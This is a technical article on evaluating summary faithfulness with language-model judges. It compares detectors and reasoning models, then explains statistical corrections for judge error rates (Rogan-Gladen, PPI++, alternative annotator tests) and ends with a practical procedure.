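The best of the original MiniCheck models, which has 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the ten datasets, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Among the summary datasets, MiniCheck did better than GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail articles and interviews but worse on XSum and council meetings.

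A later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters averaged 73.5% in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. They scored within a point of each other on AggreFact, but GPT-4o led by nearly six points on RAGTruth and seven on FaithBench. MiniCheck is therefore a reasonable substitute for GPT-4o on older summaries, but a weaker one on summaries from recent language models. It also gives only a verdict, so a developer cannot see the reason for it.

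FaithLens, by Si and colleagues, trains a judge to explain its verdicts. The team had DeepSeek-V3.2 explain its verdicts on training claims and discarded examples where the verdict was wrong, the explanation did not help, or the example did little to help with other kinds of claim. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest, then used reinforcement learning with two main rewards, one for a correct verdict and one for an explanation that leads a copy of Llama-3.1-8B without this training to the correct verdict.

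| Checker | Average macro-F1 on 12 tasks | Cost of about 1,200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |

FaithLens clearly beat GPT-4o, but with only about 100 claims per task, its 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 means little. GPT-5.2 did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries and interviews, and FaithLens did better on XSum and council meetings. Removing either the data filtering or the reinforcement learning left at least three-quarters of FaithLens's advantage over the untrained Llama model, so neither step alone explains the result. People who compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

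*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a newer detector, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities. Its AUC was 0.755 on the harder of two sets of claims from the MiniCheck benchmark. On RAGTruth, its AUC was 0.788 with a general question and 0.880 with one specifically about faithfulness, so the wording of the question still affects a trained detector's performance. These AUCs cannot be compared with FaithLens's macro-F1, so it is unclear whether Jev or FaithLens is better.

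### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The clearest test of whether this helps is to compare one model with its reasoning switched on and off, as Si and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3.2. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Summaries of | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail articles | 75.5 | 86.8 |
| XSum articles | 65.5 | 76.8 |
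| Interviews | 65.5 | 83.5 |
| Council meetings | 82.9 | 91.4 |

Over all 12 tasks, reasoning raised the average score from 76.8 to 84.4 and the cost from $0.80 to $1.20. Comparisons between different OpenAI models are less favourable to reasoning. The reasoning model o1 scored 76.8, barely more than GPT-4o's 76.1, at 19 times the price. Another reasoning model, o3, scored 82.1, below the 83.0 of GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length. These pairs differ in more than reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about its effect, but they show that developers cannot assume that a reasoning model will judge better.

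With ordinary prompts, o3-mini was no better than GPT-4o overall, but with FaithJudge it scored 4.5 points higher on FaithBench. It may have used the annotated errors better because it could compare each one with the new summary before answering.

Holistic scores show no sign of a similar benefit. In Ahn's test on SummEval, where judges gave only a number from 1 to 5, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.445 with human ratings, compared with 0.491 for its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning may help more when the judge has a specific claim to verify.

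*C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on errors planted in chains of reasoning, not in summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the errors, the reasoning model o4-mini 92.0% and GPT-4.1 82.7%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains, and o4-mini scored best once false alarms were subtracted.

A better model may also need a better prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes an update to the panel used by Jacovi and colleagues that replaces the three older judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning model GPT-5 (gpt-5-2025-08-07) and slightly modifies the prompt. The rates below follow from the published precision and recall on 320 responses.

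| Judge and prompt | Unfaithful responses flagged | Faithful responses passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 29% | 88% | 59.7 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 28% | 93% | 61.8 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 68% | 73% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 49% | 83% | 65.3 |

With the old prompt, GPT-5 found no more errors than GPT-4o. The new prompt more than doubled the share of errors GPT-5 caught, but also made it reject over a quarter of the faithful responses. The team did not try the new prompt on GPT-4o, so some of the apparent improvement from newer judges may be due to the prompt's wording.

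## Measuring and correcting the judge's error rate

A team that has a judge check thousands of summaries usually wants one number, such as the percentage that are unfaithful. The percentage that the judge flags is a biased estimate of this, because missed errors and false alarms rarely cancel out. The team can correct the estimate by measuring how often the judge makes each kind of mistake on a calibration set, a sample of summaries that both people and the judge have checked.

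The correction is simple, but it is unreliable when unfaithful summaries are rare. A few hundred human labels can then give a better estimate on their own than when used to correct a fairly accurate judge.

### From flagged summaries to unfaithful ones

Let π be the true share of unfaithful summaries and *f* the share that the judge flags. The flagged summaries consist of unfaithful ones that the judge catches and faithful ones that it wrongly rejects:

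*f* = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

*f* = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for π gives the correction:

π = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They treat "correct" as the class to detect, so their "sensitivity" and "specificity" are swapped relative to the formula above, and their result is the share of faithful summaries.

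FaithJudge's results on FaithBench with o3-mini provide rates for a worked example, although rates from such a hard benchmark serve only as an illustration. The sensitivity was 81.3% (322 of 396) and the specificity 86.7% (176 of 203). Here is what such a judge would do with 1,000 summaries, 50 of them unfaithful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Faithful | 126 | 824 | 950 |
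| Total | 167 | 833 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 16.7% of the summaries, more than three times the true share of 5%, and only 41 of its 167 flags are correct. The correction gives (0.167 + 0.867 − 1) / (0.813 + 0.867 − 1) = 0.034 / 0.680, or 5%, which matches the true share. Using 0.813 instead of 0.867 in the numerator would give −3%.

With these rates, the raw share of summaries flagged by the judge is too high when fewer than about 42% of all summaries are unfaithful and too low when more are. If 80% were unfaithful, the judge would flag only 68%.

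The raw share also understates improvements. If a developer halves the summarizer's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the share of flagged summaries falls only from 16.7% to 15.0%, because most of the flags were false alarms.

### When the measured rates are wrong

Suppose the judge's specificity on the team's own summaries is 90%, not the 86.7% measured on FaithBench. If 5% of the 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, the judge flags 136, and correcting with the FaithBench rates gives an estimate of about 0.4% unfaithful. If the true specificity is 85%, the estimate is 7.4%, and if it is 91%, the estimate is −1%, which is impossible. Each percentage point of error in the specificity moves the estimate by about 1.4 points.

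The problem is worse with a weak judge because the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. This denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The judge in the example has a *J* of 0.68. In one of the yes/no designs that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes, GPT-5.4 flagged notes with omissions only 8.5 percentage points more often than clean ones, so its *J* for omissions was 0.085. Dividing by 0.085 turns a one-point error in the flagged share into an error of about 12 points in the estimate, so this correction cannot make that judge's count of omissions reliable.

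### Confidence intervals and the size of the calibration set

Even if the calibration summaries resemble the team's own, they are only a sample, and another sample would give slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for chance in both the judged summaries and the calibration set. In the terms used here, and without their adjustments for small samples, it is

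π ± 1.96 × √[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + π² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*<sub>U</sub> + (1 − π)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*<sub>F</sub>] / *J*

where *Se* is the sensitivity, *Sp* is the specificity, *n* is the number of summaries that the judge checked, and *m*<sub>U</sub> and *m*<sub>F</sub> are the numbers of unfaithful and faithful summaries in the calibration set.

For the 1,000 summaries in the example, the margin is 7.4 points, so the interval runs from 0% to about 12%. Almost four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which the team estimated from only 203 faithful summaries. Even if the team ran the judge on an unlimited number of summaries, the margin would still be 6.5 points.

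An interval around the raw share is narrower but misleading. In the example, it would run from 14.4% to 19.0%, far above the true 5%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues of a judge with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration labels, intervals around the raw share almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The number of calibration labels needed varies from team to team. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected accuracy in that example is 0%, and much of the interval is cut off because accuracy can't fall below 0%. With the same judge and 200 labels, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide when the corrected accuracy is 33%.

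Sensitivity is especially hard to measure when errors are rare. If people label 400 random summaries and 5% are unfaithful, the team has only 20 unfaithful summaries on which to measure it. A judge that flags 16 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a Wilson interval from 58% to 92%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends Wilson intervals for a single percentage from a small sample. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, because they were usually too narrow in simulations.

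The team might also need fewer labels without the judge. Suppose it wants to estimate the 5% rate of unfaithful summaries to within 2 percentage points and has people label randomly chosen summaries. Using the judge from the example and correcting for its errors would take about 2,400 labels, even if the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. Simply counting the unfaithful summaries among those people labeled would take about 460.

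Lee and colleagues derive the general condition under which the corrected judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half the summaries are unfaithful, and above about 96% when only 5% are. None of the seven judges the team tested on comparisons of chatbot replies met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

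### Comparing two summarisers

Developers often care less about the exact error rate than about which of two summarisers is better. The judge's mistakes cancel out in that comparison only if they affect both summarisers equally, but a judge can be stricter with one model's writing than with another's, as it would be if it had a self-preference. Tamber and colleagues noticed that FaithJudge tended to flag too few summaries as unfaithful, most noticeably those by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, so a ranking based on its flags would favour these models.

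A judge that agrees closely with people can still lead researchers to find false differences between systems. Arawjo simulated ratings from biased judges on a five-point scale and counted how often a standard test found a difference between systems when there was none. For most measures of agreement, these errors were most common at values of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small bias towards one system is easily mistaken for a real difference. For yes/no verdicts, higher agreement made the errors less common but did not eliminate them.

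In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when researchers use the same measured judge error rates for two models. The study compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, when Mistral Large was the judge. PPI++ is a form of prediction-powered inference, a different kind of correction.

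| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

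In maths, the models were practically tied, but the raw verdicts put Qwen clearly ahead, and the shared correction almost doubled that apparent lead. In biology, Gemma was ahead, but both methods gave the opposite result with high confidence. The shared correction makes such mistakes larger because it divides the whole raw difference by *J*, including any part that comes from the judge treating the two models differently rather than from a difference in quality.

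Estimating the judge's error rate separately for each model avoids this bias but requires labels for both, and in biology the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model before comparing them. In biology, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a false winner. Similar values of *J* are therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates, especially when the models are close.

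The same thing can happen with summaries. Suppose two summarisers both make errors in 5% of their summaries, but the judge's specificity is 86.7% for the first and 90% for the second. If the team corrects both results with the judge's rates for the first, it will report an error rate of 5% for the first and 0.4% for the second.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average for the whole collection. It does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. For a yes/no judge, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as the judge's overall share of yes verdicts minus the average difference between its verdicts and the human labels in the sample.

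Suppose a judge flags 16.7% of 10,000 summaries as unfaithful. People label a random sample of 500 from the 10,000 and find that 5.2% are unfaithful, while the judge flags 17.6% of the same sample. The judge's rate is 12.4 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 16.7 − 12.4, or 4.3%.

This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, but an inaccurate judge makes it noisy. With the error rates from the FaithJudge example and 5% of summaries unfaithful, its variance would be about 2.6 times that of the human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. PPI++, a later version, addresses this by adding a weight, λ:

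estimate = share unfaithful in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

With λ = 1, PPI++ is the same as ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0, it uses only the human labels. λ is calculated from the data to minimise the variance. Here the best value is about 0.2, which gives 5.2% + 0.2 × (16.7% − 17.6%), or about 5.0%. With enough labels, PPI++ should be no less precise than the labels alone, although a small sample may give a poor value of λ. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels.

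The benefit of adding the judge depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as the actual number, *N*<sub>lab</sub>, divided by 1 − ρ²(1 − *N*<sub>lab</sub>/*N*), where *N* is the total number of items. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

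With the FaithJudge rates, ρ² is about 0.46 if half the summaries are unfaithful but only 0.16 if 5% are. In a collection of 10,000 summaries, combining 500 human labels with the judge's verdicts would give the same precision as about 890 labels alone in the first case and 590 in the second. A judge can therefore be useful for measuring a poor summariser but add little when the summariser is good.

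PPI and the earlier correction rely on different assumptions. PPI requires the labelled summaries to be a random sample of the collection that the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if unfaithful summaries are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the collection. Their own correction allows for this difference but requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both.

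Labelling mainly the flagged summaries, a natural way to find rare errors, breaks both assumptions. In the example with 1,000 summaries, suppose the team labels all 167 flagged summaries and one in ten of the others. It will find the 41 errors that the judge caught but only about one of the nine that it missed, so the judge's sensitivity will seem to be 98%. Counting each labelled unflagged summary ten times corrects this and gives about 80%.

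Using earlier results to choose which summaries to label next causes similar problems. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that the sampling plan does not depend on earlier answers, although newer versions relax this assumption.

### The alternative annotator test

Some teams want to know whether the judge can take the place of a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for this:

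1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers leave out one person at a time and check, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. For each person, a statistical test checks whether the judge wins or ties at least as often as the person does, minus an allowance called ε.
4. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people, after an adjustment for running several tests.

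The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test assumes that the annotators' collective answer is close to the truth. If they all overlook the same errors, as annotators often do, a judge that finds those errors is more likely to fail the test.

The results for SummEval's consistency ratings reveal another weakness. Neither judge in the table saw any examples, and the GPT-4o snapshot is not named.

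| | Share of summaries given a 5 | Pearson correlation with experts | Wins or ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.62 | 44% | Fails |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 97% | 0.10 | 87% | Passes |

Mistral-7B passed because it gave nearly every summary a 5, as the experts did, although its scores barely correlated with theirs. A program that always answered 5 would also pass. GPT-4o separated good summaries from bad ones much better but used the scale differently from the experts. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that weights each score equally, however common it is, and this version is the better choice for a team whose summaries are mostly faithful.

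On relevance, GPT-4o failed again, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini passed. Each property and each model therefore needs its own test.

The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase the disagreement by at most 10%. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers recommend the test only when alpha among the human labels is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when people barely agree.

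On SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60, so the allowed loss was 0.04. Replacing one expert with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered alpha by 0.06, to 0.54, which exceeded that limit. Replacing one with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65. Across 20 varied datasets, judges using the default prompt passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations.

A judge that passes either test can be as good as a typical annotator and still flag too many summaries, so a team that reports an error rate needs to correct the judge's raw count.

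### A procedure for using a judge

A team that wants to rely on a judge can combine these methods as follows.

1. **Define the error.** The team should decide in advance whether true but unsupported additions count as errors. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. Counting those 84 as faithful would lower its specificity from 87% to 79%.
2. **Sample the team's own texts.** A random sample should include every summariser and type of document that the team wants to measure. The team should use one part to improve the prompt and keep another for measuring the error rates, because a prompt will look better than it is on the examples used to tune it.
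3. **Have people label the sample.** At least three people should label about 100 summaries independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, so that the team can measure their agreement and run one of the replacement tests. An accurate error rate may require several hundred more labels.
4. **Measure faithfulness and coverage separately.** For coverage, people who know what readers need should write the key facts, and the team should measure how often the judge recognises that a fact is present and how often it notices that one is missing. Facts from the same summary are not independent, so the confidence interval should treat each summary as one unit.
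5. **Fix the judge.** The team should record the exact model snapshot, the prompt, the settings and the rule for combining verdicts.
6. **Report the raw and corrected results.** A reader needs the flagged share, the sensitivity and specificity with the number of labels behind each, the method of correction and the confidence interval. Fiedler adds that a comparison should give these rates for each summariser, and that researchers should weaken their claims when *J* is low or differs between models.
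7. **Measure again after any change.** A new judge or prompt can run on the existing labelled summaries, so the team should keep them, particularly because providers retire old snapshots. A new summariser or type of text needs new labels.
8. **Send doubtful cases to people.** These include flagged summaries, cases where repeated runs disagree and any summary in which a mistake would be costly.

A judge that is too inaccurate to measure an error rate can still save people a lot of reading. In the example with 1,000 summaries, reviewers who read only the 167 flagged ones could correct 41 of the 50 unfaithful summaries. About 1% of the 833 unflagged summaries would still be unfaithful. The team should also keep labelling a random sample of the unflagged summaries, because otherwise it could not tell if the judge started to miss more errors.
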